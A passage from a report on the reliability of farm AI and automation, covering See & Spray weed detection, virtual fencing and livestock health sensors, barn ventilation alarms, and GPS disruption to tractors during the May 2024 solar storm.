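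Shorter trials also show that a well-set sprayer can control weeds as well as ordinary spraying. Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing herbicide application methods with See & Spray™ technology in soybean*, found comparable control with 28.4% to 62.4% less of the herbicide that farmers apply after weeds emerge. Science Societies' *Targeted weed management with precision sprayers in corn and soybean* also reports comparable control with less herbicide in Nebraska trials of See & Spray and a rival system from Greeneye. The herbicide savings in Nebraska varied from year to year, mostly with the density of weeds, so a setting that lets weeds multiply will eventually save less.

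### Conditions that hide a weed

The sensitivity setting and the kind of weed matter most, followed by the weed's size. In the 11 trials, the sprayer hit 98% of morning glories, 93% of pigweeds and 85% of yellow nutsedge, averaged over the other conditions. Nutsedge has thin, upright leaves, so little of it is visible to a camera pointing down from the boom.

Crop leaves can hide weeds altogether. In those trials, the sprayer hit slightly fewer weeds within the crop row (94.9%) than between rows (96.1%), but all the sprays came within about six weeks of planting. *Agronomic and Technical Evaluation of Herbicide Spot Spraying in Maize* found a much larger effect later in the season, with a sprayer that followed weed maps made from drone photographs. An early spray controlled 86% of the weeds and a late one only 20%, probably because maize leaves covered seedlings that had come up after heavy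 rain. Boom cameras are much closer to the ground and might detect more of these seedlings.

Speed had no visible effect within the range See & Spray allows, according to the Arkansas advice sheet. The 2027 models can spray faster, so the effect of speed will need retesting. Countryman's *John Deere unveils next-generation tech* reports that these models also have lights along the whole boom for night work, but it gives no hit rates in the dark. The 11 trials didn't vary dust or light. Dust could hide leaves from the camera and also bind glyphosate, a common weedkiller, before the plant absorbs it.

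Weed detectors struggle even more with new fields and new species. Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture*, trained a fast detector on each of seven public image collections and tested it on all seven. Average precision was 60.3% on new images from the same collection and 14.8% on the other collections. The highest score on a different collection was 56.2%, between two collections that both contain Palmer amaranth. The causes of the drop are much the same as for leaf photographs.

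This measure overstates the problem for a sprayer, because it requires an accurate box around each plant, while a nozzle wets a wide strip. *Towards practical object detection for weed spraying in precision agriculture* points out more generally that such scores give no insight into how well a system manages weeds. Even so, a detector whose score falls by three quarters is probably missing many plants entirely.

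In *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026) changed the field and the crop but kept the drone's height and the region the same. Their measure is more lenient about how closely the detector's boxes must match the weeds. A detector trained in cotton scored 57.8% in soybean, compared with 76.8% for one trained in soybean. A detector trained in soybean scored 7.5% in cotton, compared with 37.4% for one trained in cotton. After the team added 25 labelled images from the new field, the soybean score rose to 80.0%, but the cotton score reached only 9.4%. A few local images can therefore restore a detector's performance, but the detector still needs to be tested in the new field.

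A change of year within one crop is closer to what a farmer faces. *WeedsGalore (2025)* tested models on maize from a different field and year, where patches left unsprayed were covered in weeds. A model trained on drone images of maize from the same project found the heavy weed cover, while one trained on another collection marked no vegetation at all. Commercial developers presumably have far more images than any of these teams, so their models may work better on unfamiliar farms.

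### From missed weeds to next year's seeds

*Winter Conference 2025 Next Level Spraying*, from the spraying equipment seller Precision Planting, says that a female waterhemp growing among crops produces 28,000 to 160,000 viable seeds and that 40% of the seeds die each year. Palmer amaranth is a close relative, so these figures allow a rough estimate for the Arkansas plots. The table assumes that half the surviving plants are female and uses the lower seed count.

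| Step | Whole plot sprayed | Highest sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving plants per hectare | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
| Female plants per hectare | 134 | 172 | 690 |
| New seeds per m² | 375 | 480 | 1,932 |
| Still alive a year later, per m² | 225 | 288 | 1,159 |

At the lowest setting, one surviving plant on every seven square metres adds nearly 2,000 seeds to each square metre in one autumn. Using the upper seed count would make every figure in the last two rows almost six times as large. The estimate is crude, but it is of the same order as the rise the researchers measured in soil samples over three years. Because a few survivors shed so many seeds, a field can look clean at harvest, with only one survivor on every 29 square metres at the highest setting, and still have a weed problem the next spring.

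Ordinary spraying also left some weeds alive, but the camera-guided sprayer left 75 more per hectare at its highest setting and 1,112 more at its lowest.

### When survivors speed up resistance

A weed that the spray misses completely doesn't make the population more resistant by surviving. Suppose a field has 10,000 pigweeds, of which 10 are resistant, and the herbicide kills 99% of the other plants it hits. If the sprayer hits every plant, about 100 susceptible plants survive alongside the 10 resistant ones, so 9% of the survivors are resistant. If it hits only 53.2%, some 4,700 susceptible plants survive, and the resistant share is 0.2%. The missed plants dilute the resistance. (Entomologists use the same effect on purpose when they ask farmers to leave part of a field free of an insecticidal crop.)

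This is only partly reassuring, because the same 10 resistant plants survive in both cases. A much larger population also produces more seeds, which gives new resistance mutations more chances to appear.

The main danger is that weeds missed by the first spray will be too large to control by the next. Farmers usually wait about two weeks between sprays, and Palmer amaranth can grow up to 29 cm in one week. Glufosinate, the main herbicide in the Arkansas soybean trial, controls weeds poorly once they exceed about 8 cm. Norsworthy says in Talk Business & Politics that pigweeds missed by the first spray could not be controlled by the follow-up and produced seed. The second spray gives overgrown plants a dose that kills some and only injures others, and those that tolerate the herbicide slightly better are more likely to set seed. A plant at the edge of the spray fan can also get a partial dose,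 even on the first pass.

Weeds that survive being sprayed hasten resistance, while those that are never sprayed mostly don't. Nobody has yet measured which effect is stronger with camera sprayers. The Arkansas trial counted plants and seeds but left for later work whether the survivors had become more resistant. The question matters a great deal in Arkansas, where one Palmer amaranth population already resists seven groups of herbicides.

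### Spraying less, and the case for a backup

Spraying less herbicide reduces the amount that can drift onto wild plants or wash into streams, and the cuts in the Arkansas trial were large enough to count towards American rules that protect endangered species. The total saving was smaller than the headline figure because the spray at planting still covered the whole field. But the highest setting achieved most of the reduction with few extra weeds, so on this evidence a farmer can have both cleaner water and weed control. The lowest setting cut the sprayed area by a further 17 percentage points in the first of the later sprays, but that doesn't justify a fourfold increase in seeding pigweeds.

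To guard against missed weeds, a sprayer can apply a low dose everywhere and a higher one where the camera finds weeds. Precision Planting already advertises a system that varies the rate with the severity of the weeds. But a low dose backs up the camera only if it kills the weeds that the camera misses. It may kill very small seedlings, but a larger weed hidden under a leaf gets a partial dose that favours resistance. The low dose also reduces the herbicide saving. With half a dose everywhere and a full dose on the 57.9% of the area sprayed at the highest setting, the farmer saves 21% instead of 42%. Avent and colleagues suggest a safer version, with the standard dose over the whole field and an extra dose on detected weeds, but this gives up the saving on the standard dose.

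Residual herbicides are a better backup because they stay in the soil and kill seedlings as they emerge, including weeds that no camera could have seen. John Deere's *Target Spraying with Dual Product Solution System for Waterhemp in Soybeans* describes a 2021 trial in Illinois that sprayed a residual over the whole field and a second herbicide only on detected weeds. The company reports 7% better control with 47% less herbicide. This is the company's own result from one field, but the Arkansas trial is consistent with it. In that trial, the camera also controlled where the residual was sprayed during the season. By the next spray, new weeds averaged 840 per hectare where the whole plot had received the residual, 989 at the highest camera setting and 4,310 at the lowest.

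Doing this in one pass requires two tanks. The University of Arkansas System Division of Agriculture's *Precision Agriculture Research Measures Effectiveness of See & Spray Technology* explains that farmers with a single-tank machine must either target the residual too or cross the field twice. The Weed Science Society of America's *Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI's Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (2026) likewise recommends two-tank machines as they reach the market. The backup has its own ecological drawback: S-metolachlor, the residual in the first of the later Arkansas sprays, dissolves fairly easily and often turns up in streams.

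Farmers can check any of these arrangements with the method from the 11 trials. They can add blue dye to the tank, spray a few strips at different settings and walk the rows straight afterwards to count pigweeds without dye. This takes about an hour and shows the misses while the plants are still small enough to kill. Farmers should repeat the check after every software update, since a new model or threshold can change the hit rate without changing the name on the screen. Avent and colleagues propose a more permanent fix, in which the operator enters the size of weed to kill and the software picks a threshold that hits more than 90% of them.

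## Virtual fences and health sensors for livestock

Livestock farms use AI and automatic control on animals that can learn, panic and follow one another. A virtual fence uses a collar that tracks the animal's position by satellite and, at a boundary set on a map, gives a warning sound and then an electric pulse. Farmers use health sensors to infer lameness, heat (readiness to mate) or illness from movement, sound, milk or images.

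With a virtual fence, the animal does most of the learning. The collar follows a fairly simple rule, and cattle learn over a few days what its sound means. Like a model trained on one farm, they can respond wrongly when conditions differ from those they learned in.

### How cattle learn a boundary they can't see

In eShepherd, a commercial system, the collar plays a rising tone for 2.5 seconds when the animal approaches the line. If the animal turns away, the tone stops and no pulse follows. If it keeps going, it gets an 800-volt pulse lasting less than a second. After three tones and pulses without a retreat, the system counts the animal as escaped, stops the cues and alerts the farmer. Nofence, a rival system, works similarly. *Stress indicators in dairy cows adapting to virtual fencing* lists the Nofence pulse as 0.2 joules over one second, whereas an ordinary electric fence can deliver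 up to 5 joules in under a hundredth of a second.

Cattle seem to learn a virtual fence's tone more than the fence's location. In *Tech-Savvy Beef Cattle?*, six heifers learned to respond to the tone within about 48 hours. When the researchers moved the fence line, the heifers walked onto the newly opened land within about four hours.

A much larger trial shows how uneven the learning is. Pinto, Bodt and colleagues (2026), in *Animal Individual Factors Dictate Learning Strategy*, put eShepherd collars on 171 beef cattle in eastern Germany with no experience of virtual fences. Over 12 days the collars gave 3,817 tones and 1,544 pulses, about 22 and nine per animal. The average success ratio, the share of tones that no pulse followed, rose from 50% on the first day to 83% on the last. Cattle crossed the virtual fence 37 times, all between the second and fourth days, and a wire fence stood behind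 it to contain any that crossed.

By the end, roughly one tone in six still led to a pulse, though results varied widely between animals. One animal heard 101 tones but took only 11 pulses, and four never triggered the collar, perhaps because they copied their neighbours. Animals under 13 months did well at first but became less consistent, while adults started badly and finished best. An earlier trial with 12 animals had reached a 97% success rate. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the smaller herd and paddock in that trial gave each animal more practice, and that switching the fence off at night in their own trial slowed learning. A rancher with a large mixed herd should probably plan for the slower learning.

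### Feed, fright and untrained companions

On the sixth day of the German trial, someone accidentally placed feed near the virtual line. More animals crowded the boundary, and the success ratio fell to 56%. But a virtual fence can still hold when there is better feed on the other side. In *Virtual Fencing Technology Excludes Beef Cattle from an Environmentally Sensitive Area*, a 44-day trial, collars kept 20 cattle away from regenerating saplings 99.8% of the time, even though the protected side ended up with about twice as much feed, of about twice the quality. That was one group in one paddock, and we can't tell from it what cattle would do once their own side was nearly bare.

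A fright can send much of a trained herd across a virtual fence at once. *Incorporating virtual fencing to manage yearling steers on extensive rangelands* followed 30 steers on open range. On the seventh day in one pasture, 21 of them were resting near the virtual boundary when they suddenly crossed it together, apparently startled, and they stayed out for 3.1 hours on average. The other crossings in that grazing period involved single steers.

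Herd instinct also makes it risky to mix trained and untrained animals. *Social influence on the effectiveness of virtual fencing in sheep* tested flocks in which all, two thirds or one third of the sheep were subject to the fence. The fence held the first two flocks but not the last, where about half of the warning tones ended in an electric pulse, compared with 22% when every sheep got the cues. The test lasted only two days and cattle may differ, but a rancher who buys new stock or has many collars fail could have the same problem.

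### How wide a buffer the position error requires

The collar acts on its estimate of where the animal is. An error in that estimate can trigger a tone or pulse when the animal is well inside its pasture, or let the animal walk into a stream before the collar reacts.

Pinto and colleagues carried their collars along a surveyed route on the farm and found an average error of 1.18 m. *Virtual fencing in remote boreal forests* tested Nofence collars on much more difficult terrain. The average error was 4.6 m for stationary collars, and larger under closed canopy. For collars on free-ranging cattle, it was 10.8 m and increased with the ruggedness of the land. The two studies used different products, so terrain may not explain all of the difference. But Bork, Lopes and Harland (2025), in *Static evaluation of a virtual fence collar*, used the same collars in each habitat and also found them less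 accurate in forest than in shrubland or grassland.

These figures can be turned into a buffer, the distance to leave between the virtual line and whatever it protects. Only the part of the error at right angles to the line matters, since an error along the line doesn't put the animal on the wrong side. If errors point equally often in every direction, that part has a standard deviation of

σ = √[(mean² + SD²) / 2]

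where the mean and SD (standard deviation) are those of the measured distance error. For cattle moving through forest, with a mean of 10.8 m and an SD of 6.8 m, σ is about 9.0 m. Under a normal distribution, the error towards the protected side exceeds 1.64σ in 5% of positions and 2.33σ in 1%.

| Conditions | Error, mean ± SD | Buffer that covers 95% of positions | Buffer that covers 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
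| Carried along a route on a German farm | 1.18 ± 0.47 m | 1.5 m | 2.1 m |
| Left in place, boreal forest | 4.6 ± 3.2 m | 6.5 m | 9.2 m |
| On moving cattle, boreal forest | 10.8 ± 6.8 m | 15 m | 21 m |

The forest figures are probably too low, because the stationary errors there tended to fall in a particular direction, depending on which way the slope faced. A boundary on one side of a valley could therefore be off by several metres for hours, and averaging more positions wouldn't correct it.

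Positions on the map are also inexact. *Foundations of Virtual Fencing*, from Rangelands Gateway, an information site for American ranchers, gives the accuracy of a position recorded on a smartphone as about 33 feet (10 m). Adding that to the 21 m gives 31 m, close to the 100 feet (30 m) that the site's *Foundations of Virtual Fence* recommends leaving around critical places such as water and gates. Neither figure allows for the animal's movement, which adds up to about 10 m if a cow walks at one metre a second through three tones and three pulses.

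Along one kilometre of stream, a 21 m buffer takes 2.1 hectares out of grazing on each bank. On a large ranch that hardly matters, but a narrow wooded paddock might have little usable grass left. Ranchers can reduce the loss by running the fence line across open, even ground, as the boreal study advises, instead of along the edge of the trees.

### Lost signal, flat batteries and bad maps

A virtual fence may keep working after the collars lose their mobile signal. *Differential response of Angus-Hereford and Rarámuri Criollo cattle* describes Nofence collars that can store information for two weeks without a connection, and whose active boundary someone nearby can remove over Bluetooth. This suggests that the main danger is that the rancher can't change an outdated boundary remotely, for instance when a fire or flood approaches. The rancher may also learn of an escape too late.

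In a winter trial in Alberta reported by ABP Daily, the collars' solar-charged batteries stayed between 85 and 100% full on average despite the cold. Harland (2024), who took part in the trial, also found robust network connections in her Alberta tests, though these were on tame pasture with only small patches of forest. Early hardware was much less reliable. *Does Virtual Fencing Work for Grazing Dairy Cattle?* reports that cows stayed in their allotted area 99% of the time over six days, but cites an earlier study in which five of 11 prototype collars malfunctioned. An animal whose collar fails can lead the others out, as the unfenced sheep could.

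A wrong map can do more harm than a missing signal. Rangelands Gateway warns that misplaced fences, gates or ponds on the map can trap an animal in a corner or cut it off from water. The collar then delivers a pulse when the animal tries to reach the water, and animals that learn to push through the pulses become harder to contain anywhere. A rancher can find these map errors before switching the pulses on by carrying a collar along the planned line and past each trough and gate.

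### What a crossing costs the animal and the land

Most of the welfare evidence is reassuring when the collars work. Drone footage from the German trial shows mainly mild reactions, such as a slow turn or a shake of the head. Jumping and bucking were rare, and became rarer after the third day. *Virtual Fencing Is Comparable to Electric Tape Fencing for Cattle Behavior* found that the two fences had similar effects on behavior, although cattle crossed the virtual line while they were learning. These trials mostly tested animals that could predict and avoid the electric pulse. Under trees, a collar's position estimate can drift, and cattle lose that control because turning away from the sound may not stop it. How much this distresses them is not well measured.

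Researchers usually report the share of time that animals spent in the right place, which is a poor measure of damage to the land. In the sapling trial, 0.2% of 44 days for 20 cattle is at most 42 cow-hours, enough to browse many young trees if the cattle spent it all there. On the range, only 0.69% of the steers' recorded positions in that pasture were true breaches. The figure was 4.4%, about six times too high, before the researchers removed position errors. Yet even with so few breaches, the single fright led to about 65 steer-hours of grazing and trampling on the wrong side of the fence (21 steers for 3.1 hours each). This would be trivial if spread over a hillside, but on a wet streambank it could break down the edge and foul the water.

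The trials provide little evidence about long-term protection. In *Temporary Exclusion of Cattle from a Riparian Zone Using Virtual Fencing Technology*, a virtual fence kept ten cattle off a riverbank for ten days, after which they went back in. Bank plants and saplings need protection for years, during which feed runs short, collars wear out and new animals join the herd.

Still, without virtual fencing, many streams would realistically have no fence at all. Wire is expensive, slow to move, hard to put up on steep ground and dangerous to wildlife. NRCS's *Virtual Fence Systems for Managing Livestock* (2025), a fact sheet from the US government's farmland conservation service, lists rotational grazing and the protection of streambanks and wetlands among the uses. It also warns that trees and slopes can interfere with the collars. Keeping cattle off a streambank 99% of the time would be a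 great improvement on open access, but 99% is not enough beside a busy road, where one crossing can kill, so the rancher needs wire there.

### Health sensors and who has checked them

Health sensors can monitor every animal all day, which no farmer can do. Lying down for longer than usual may be a sign of lameness, and a change in milk may be a sign of mastitis, a painful udder infection. *Wearable Collar Technologies for Dairy Cows* describes a collar that texts the farmer the location of a cow calving on pasture. If the alarm is right, the animal gets help hours or days sooner.

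Manufacturers have sold many of these products with little outside evidence. *A Systematic Review on Commercially Available and Validated Sensor Technologies* (Stygar, Gómez and colleagues, 2021) found 42 studies, among 1,111 publications, that tested dairy sensors on animals other than those used to build them. These studies covered 30 tools. *A Systematic Review on Validated Precision Livestock Farming Technologies for Pig Production* (Gómez, Stygar and colleagues, 2021) counted 83 technologies on the market for pigs. Both reviews are five years old, so some products will have gained evidence or been replaced since.

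Even a test on new animals may take place in the same barn, in which case it can't show whether the sensor works with another farm's floor, feed or milking machine.

### A mastitis detector on a farm it hasn't seen

Dharejo, Kashongwe and colleagues (2025), in *Farm-Specific Effects in Predicting Mastitis by Applying Machine Learning Models*, tested this on four German dairy farms with milking robots. They had 5.88 million milking records from 4,139 cows, including milk yield, cell counts and the milk's electrical conductivity. A cow counted as sick on the day she was treated for mastitis. They trained six kinds of model on each farm's own earlier records, then on records from the other three farms.

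The table gives the results for logistic regression, one of the simplest models. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick case above a healthy one, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Farm | Sick cases caught: own data / other farms' data | False-alarm rate: own / other | AUC: own / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 88% / 89% | 8% / 12% | 96% / 95% |
| G | 86% / 74% | 5% / 3% | 98% / 96% |
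| H | 71% / 45% | 19% / 10% | 83% / 81% |
| M | 85% / 87% | 8% / 10% | 96% / 96% |

Performance on Farms B and M barely dropped with this model. On Farm H, the detector trained elsewhere missed more than half of the sick cases. Overall accuracy there still rose from 81% to 89%, because healthy days far outnumber sick ones and the detector raised fewer false alarms. The accuracy figure could therefore mislead buyers, since it rose even though cows would get worse care.

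Farm H's AUC barely changed, so the model still ranked its cows about as well as before. The problem was mostly that the threshold for raising an alarm didn't transfer. Pooling data from all four farms, including H, didn't fix this; sensitivity was 43%. Dharejo and colleagues recommend tuning a model for each farm. Because the ranking held up, it seems worth first trying the simpler step of resetting the threshold using some months of local treatment records.

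That would bring back the false alarms. If all 560 cows on Farm H are in milk, a false-alarm rate of 19% means about 106 healthy cows are flagged every day, and a rate of 10% means 56. Cows are sick on so few days that nearly all alarms are false at either setting, as with the rare leaf disease at the start of the report. The study overstates the problem somewhat because it counts an alarm the day before treatment as false, though that may be the early warning a farmer wants.

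Farm H was also the only farm with a different make of robot, which Dharejo and colleagues suggest may explain its poor results. With only one such farm, nobody can separate the effect of the robot from that of the herd or of how the farm decides which cows to treat. The test periods also differed, since the own-farm figures cover only 2023 and early 2024.

Results vary as much in other studies. *The Importance of Low Daily Risk for the Prediction of Treatment Events* used 794 cows on three farms. Its average AUC for lameness was 67% within a farm and 61% over all pairings of training and test farm, while mastitis hardly changed (73% and 72%). Lameness detection was weak even within a farm. Buyers should also ask what a maker means by a cross-farm test. *Video-Based Detection of Dairy Cow Hoof-Slipping Behaviour* describes a "cross-farm validation" in which the model was first retrained on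 the new farm. This shows that the method can be adapted, but each farm needs new labelled footage.

### The same farm a year later

Uka, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize*, tried to detect only whether a cow was lying or standing. They combined movement data from collars with data from a stomach sensor and a weather station, and trained their models on a German beef herd in 2024. The F1 score, averaged over the two postures, was 0.99 when they split the observations at random and 0.89 when they tested each cow with a model trained without her data. On 43 new cows from the same farm in 2025, it was 0.49.

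The true drop is probably smaller. The separate scores for 2025 were 0.86 for standing and 0.41 for lying, which average 0.64, not the overall score of 0.49. Most likely, some cows showed only one posture during the three days of observation, and the overall score counted the missing one as zero. Still, the score for lying alone halved from 0.81 to 0.41, so the failure is real. A lameness alarm that relies on lying time would have had little reliable data to use.

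The additional sensors made the 2025 results worse. With the collar alone, the score for lying was 0.52, and adding only the stomach sensor cut it to 0.14. In 2024 the same sensors had improved the results, probably because they helped the model recognise particular days and conditions. The data came from nine summer days in one year and three in the next, all before noon, so a model trained on a full year of data might perform better. Splitting the observations at random hid the problem, as it did with leaf photographs.

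Like disease apps, health sensors should be judged by comparing a herd that has them with a similar herd that doesn't. The comparison should cover how soon sick animals get treatment and how many recover.

### When barn ventilation fails

Pigs and poultry in closed barns depend on fans, usually run by an automatic controller. If the fans stop on a hot day, the heat can kill the animals within hours. In a Swedish study, Nimmermark found that power failure was the most common cause of ventilation breakdowns; other causes included faulty control equipment and damaged fans. In *Avoid production losses in swine due to heat stress*, the Ontario government likewise attributes most heat deaths in pig barns to power cuts without a backup, and neither source attributes the breakdowns or deaths to a learned model.

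The Daily Advertiser's *baked to death* reports that pigs died at an Australian piggery run by the breeding company PIC after the ventilation failed overnight. The system alerted a security firm in Brisbane, but the firm couldn't reach the employees on call, and staff found the dead animals the next morning. A veterinary investigation attributed the deaths to lack of ventilation. The report doesn't establish why the fans stopped, so it provides evidence about the alarm but not about the controller.

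A second phone number for the alarm might have saved those pigs, though smarter climate control wouldn't have. Teagasc, Ireland's farm research and advisory agency, points out that the outcome depends on who receives the alarm and what they do next. An Irish quality scheme calls for testing ventilation alarms at least once a week. A useful test is to cut power to the fans at night, with someone standing by to restore it, and time how long a person responding to the alarm takes to reach the barn.

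## The solar storm of May 2024 and failures shared by many farms

On 10 May 2024, in the middle of maize planting, a solar storm disrupted the satellite positioning that steers tractors across the American Midwest. A receiver calculates the tractor's position by geometry, and a controller turns the wheels to keep it on a stored line, so the steering isn't itself AI. The storm is still relevant to farm AI because driverless machines and virtual fence collars rely on the same signal, and because it hit many farms on the same afternoon.

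Scientists call the May 2024 solar storm the Gannon storm, after the late space weather researcher Jennifer Gannon. It was the first storm since October 2003 to reach G5, the top of the US government's scale, according to *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025). In 2003, less than 10% of large farm machinery relied on GPS, experts told MPR News for *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026). By 2024, farmers were using GPS on about 70% of planted land in the US, according to farmdoc daily's *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* (2024), so this was the first storm of its strength since GPS use became widespread on farms.

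### How a base station corrects a position

A receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites and converts the times into distances. On the way down, each signal crosses the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that contains free electrons. The electrons delay the signal, and the receiver mistakes the delay for extra distance. In metres, the error is

error = 40.3 × TEC / f²

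where f is the signal's frequency in hertz and TEC, the total electron content, is the number of free electrons in a column one metre square along the signal's path. At the main GPS frequency of 1.575 GHz, each TEC unit (10¹⁶ electrons) adds about 16 cm.

Simple receivers subtract a typical delay that they compute from a model of the quiet ionosphere. NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center explains in *Space Weather and GPS Systems* that this model is no longer accurate in a storm. A leaf classifier fails in a similar way on photographs unlike those it learned from. Better receivers compare two frequencies to measure the delay, but a very disturbed ionosphere can make them lose the signal.

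Farmers who need accuracy to a few centimetres use real-time kinematic positioning, or RTK. A base station at a surveyed point compares its measurements with its known location and radios corrections to nearby tractors. These corrections cancel errors that the base and the tractor share. ESA's *RTK Fundamentals* (2011) gives the range of one base as about 10 to 20 km. Within that range, satellite signals to the base and the tractor normally pass through nearly the same part of the ionosphere.

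RTK also measures distance in wavelengths of the satellite's radio signal, each about 19 cm long. The receiver can measure a fraction of a wave very precisely, but it must work out how many whole waves lie between it and the satellite. According to ESA, the difference in the ionosphere between base and tractor is the main obstacle to this step over longer distances. A difference of one TEC unit amounts to 16 cm, almost a whole wave.

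In a storm, a correction can even make the position worse. Suppose the errors at the base and the tractor each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ. Subtracting one from the other leaves a variance of

2σ²(1 − ρ)

After correction, the variance of the tractor's error is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where σ² is the variance of the uncorrected error at both the tractor and the base station, and ρ is the correlation between those two errors. The correction therefore reduces the error only if ρ is above 0.5. On a calm day, ρ is close to one and the correction removes nearly all the error. If the two errors are unrelated, the typical error is 41% larger than with no correction. *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025) describes columns of auroral light in which the electron content rose from less than 10 units to more than 60. That rise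 adds at least 8 m to a measured distance, and a tractor could be under such a column while its base station was not.

### From Friday afternoon to Sunday

The first reports of trouble came from North Dakota at about 3 pm on Friday, followed by states further south. Farms told Griffin and colleagues that signals were degraded for roughly four hours that afternoon and evening, with after-effects for two more days. MPR News describes a longer interruption, with GPS largely out for a couple of days in the Dakotas and northern Minnesota.

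Younas, Nishimura and colleagues measured GPS position errors with research receivers fixed to the ground, so any apparent movement was an error (*Spatio‐Temporal Evolution of Mid‐Latitude GPS Scintillation and Position Errors*, 2025). Errors reached 70 m in the central US on 10 May and 10 m the next day, when the aurora intensified again. The worst disruption lasted about six hours, according to Space.com's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* (2025). The 70 m figure is a maximum for receivers without a base station, so it doesn't describe a typical tractor. But a Kentucky farmer told Strip-Till Farmer that his sprayer was more than 30 feet (9 m) off by the time he finished a field, and more than 60 feet off the next morning.

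At 6:30 pm on Friday, LandMark Implement, a John Deere dealer with 20 stores in Nebraska and Kansas, advised its customers by text message to switch off RTK and use Deere's satellite-delivered corrections instead. The RTK base stations were sending out bad corrections, which caused drastic shifts in position and heading. By Saturday morning, the dealer believed the satellite-delivered corrections were "extremely compromised" as well. Precision Farming Dealer published the messages in *Geomagnetic Storms Affect GPS Signals, Deere Dealer Warns Customers*.

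The dealer also described a pass only 10 inches from the neighbouring one, when maize rows are usually 30 inches apart. The receiver was showing a value that normally means good accuracy, but that value reflects how well the satellites are spread across the sky and doesn't account for the ionosphere. A driver could look back and see the crooked row, but a driverless planter that checked only this value would have kept going.

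Deere and its dealer LandMark disagree about how well the newer receivers worked during the storm. Deere claims in *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm* that its latest series "held its own" and that farmers can get accuracy within an inch whatever happens in space. LandMark agreed that the older models did worse, because they use two satellite constellations instead of four, but wrote that the newer ones also lost accuracy and were not a cure-all. LandMark's account seems more credible, because it wrote during the storm and had a commercial reason to praise the newer receivers, which it sells.

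Some farmers stopped work. Kevin Kenney, a Nebraska farmer, said in 404 Media's *Solar Storm Knocks Out Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season* that tractors were standing at the ends of the fields. Others kept planting, but in crooked rows and without section control, which shuts off seed or spray over ground the machine has already covered. One Minnesota farmer told MPR News that her planter had no manual setting.

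Farmers also faced problems later in fields planted that weekend, because the stored guidance lines no longer matched the rows. LandMark warned that automatic steering along those lines would be difficult or impossible when farmers returned to spray, fertilise and harvest. A sprayer that follows the wrong line can crush plants, treat some strips twice and miss others. Nobody has measured the ecological damage, but it was probably small compared with the losses from late planting.

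### Where the loss estimates come from

Griffin and colleagues estimated the loss by multiplying the yield lost per acre by the acres a planter covers in an hour, the hours lost, the number of farms affected and the price of maize. A 16-row planter covers 21.2 acres an hour, so a four-hour stop delays planting on 84.8 acres (34 hectares). Maize in Illinois yields an average of 203 bushels an acre (a bushel of maize weighs about 25 kg). They assumed that maize planted that week reaches 98% of its potential yield and maize planted three weeks later reaches 74%, a loss of 48.7 bushels an acre. At $4 a bushel, this costs the farm about $16,500.

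Across 12 states, 158,315 farms used satellite guidance. The share that used a vulnerable type of correction is unknown, so the study calculated totals for both 25% and 75%. The table gives these totals in millions of dollars.

| Farms affected and planter size | Planted one week late | Two weeks late | Three weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 12 rows | 70 | 247 | 424 |
| 25%, 16 rows | 94 | 329 | 565 |
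| 75%, 12 rows | 212 | 742 | 1,272 |
| 75%, 16 rows | 282 | 988 | 1,695 |

The $565 million loss that Klaudt (2025) gives in *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?* is one cell of this table, though Klaudt calls it "assumed". The billion dollars in MPR News's headline may come from Griffin's slides on AgManager.info, where Griffin describes about $1 billion as conservative. That description is hard to reconcile with the table, because only two of the 12 totals exceed $1 billion.

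The estimated loss depends as much on the yield penalty as on the number of farms. The 24-point drop comes from a farm planning guide that also allows for limited harvest time. Another Illinois source, which Griffin and colleagues cite, gives a drop of 10 points for maize planted on 31 May instead of 10 May. Using that figure would reduce the estimate from $565 million to about $235 million. The method also assumes that every farm with satellite guidance, whatever it grows, would have been planting maize for those four hours.

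Other omissions, such as longer outages in the north, damage to other crops and the cost of crooked rows, make the estimate too low. None of the totals uses harvest records from affected fields, so they show only that one afternoon's outage could plausibly have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a loss of $565 million would equal only about 1.5 bushels per acre of Midwestern maize, less than 1% of the crop.

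### Ten expected failures, or a thousand at once

The storm caused a shared failure, one that affects many farms at once because they rely on the same model, signal or supplier. An average failure rate doesn't measure this risk. If 1,000 farms each face a 1% chance of failure in a season, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, whether the farms fail independently or all together.

| | Independent failures | Fully shared failure |
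|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per season | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a season with no failures | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 farms fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |
| Chance of ten seasons with no failures | Practically zero | 90% |

If failures were independent, more than 20 farms would fail in fewer than one season in 500. Neighbours could lend a planter, and a river could dilute the surplus nitrate from ten fields. Neither would work if all 1,000 farms failed. If the damage grew with the square of the number of failing farms, the expected damage would be about 110 units with independent failures and 10,000 units, or 91 times as much, with shared ones.

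The last row matters most for testing. A developer would have about ten failures a year to learn from if farms failed independently, but would probably see none for a decade if they all shared the same weakness. In the fully shared case, ten good seasons on 1,000 farms amount to ten successful trials rather than 10,000. Real systems fall between these two cases. The storm, for example, affected farms differently depending on their location, receiver and type of correction.

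### The same algorithm across a monoculture

A 2022 argument applies this concern to farm AI used on monocultures, which are large areas planted with a single genetic type of crop. If the same algorithms irrigate, fertilise and inspect them all, one model error or badly calibrated sensors could cause over-fertilising across the whole area, which could damage the soil's microbes and make crops fail on a large scale. Another risk in the argument is that farms may come to depend on a few machine learning platforms, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which would give attackers a central target.

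In 1970, a leaf blight destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop because most of the hybrids shared a trait that made them susceptible. The policy that over-fertilised simulated Iowa maize in the 1983 heatwave is some evidence that shared software carries a similar risk. If every farm in the district had used it during that heatwave, they would probably all have made much the same mistake.

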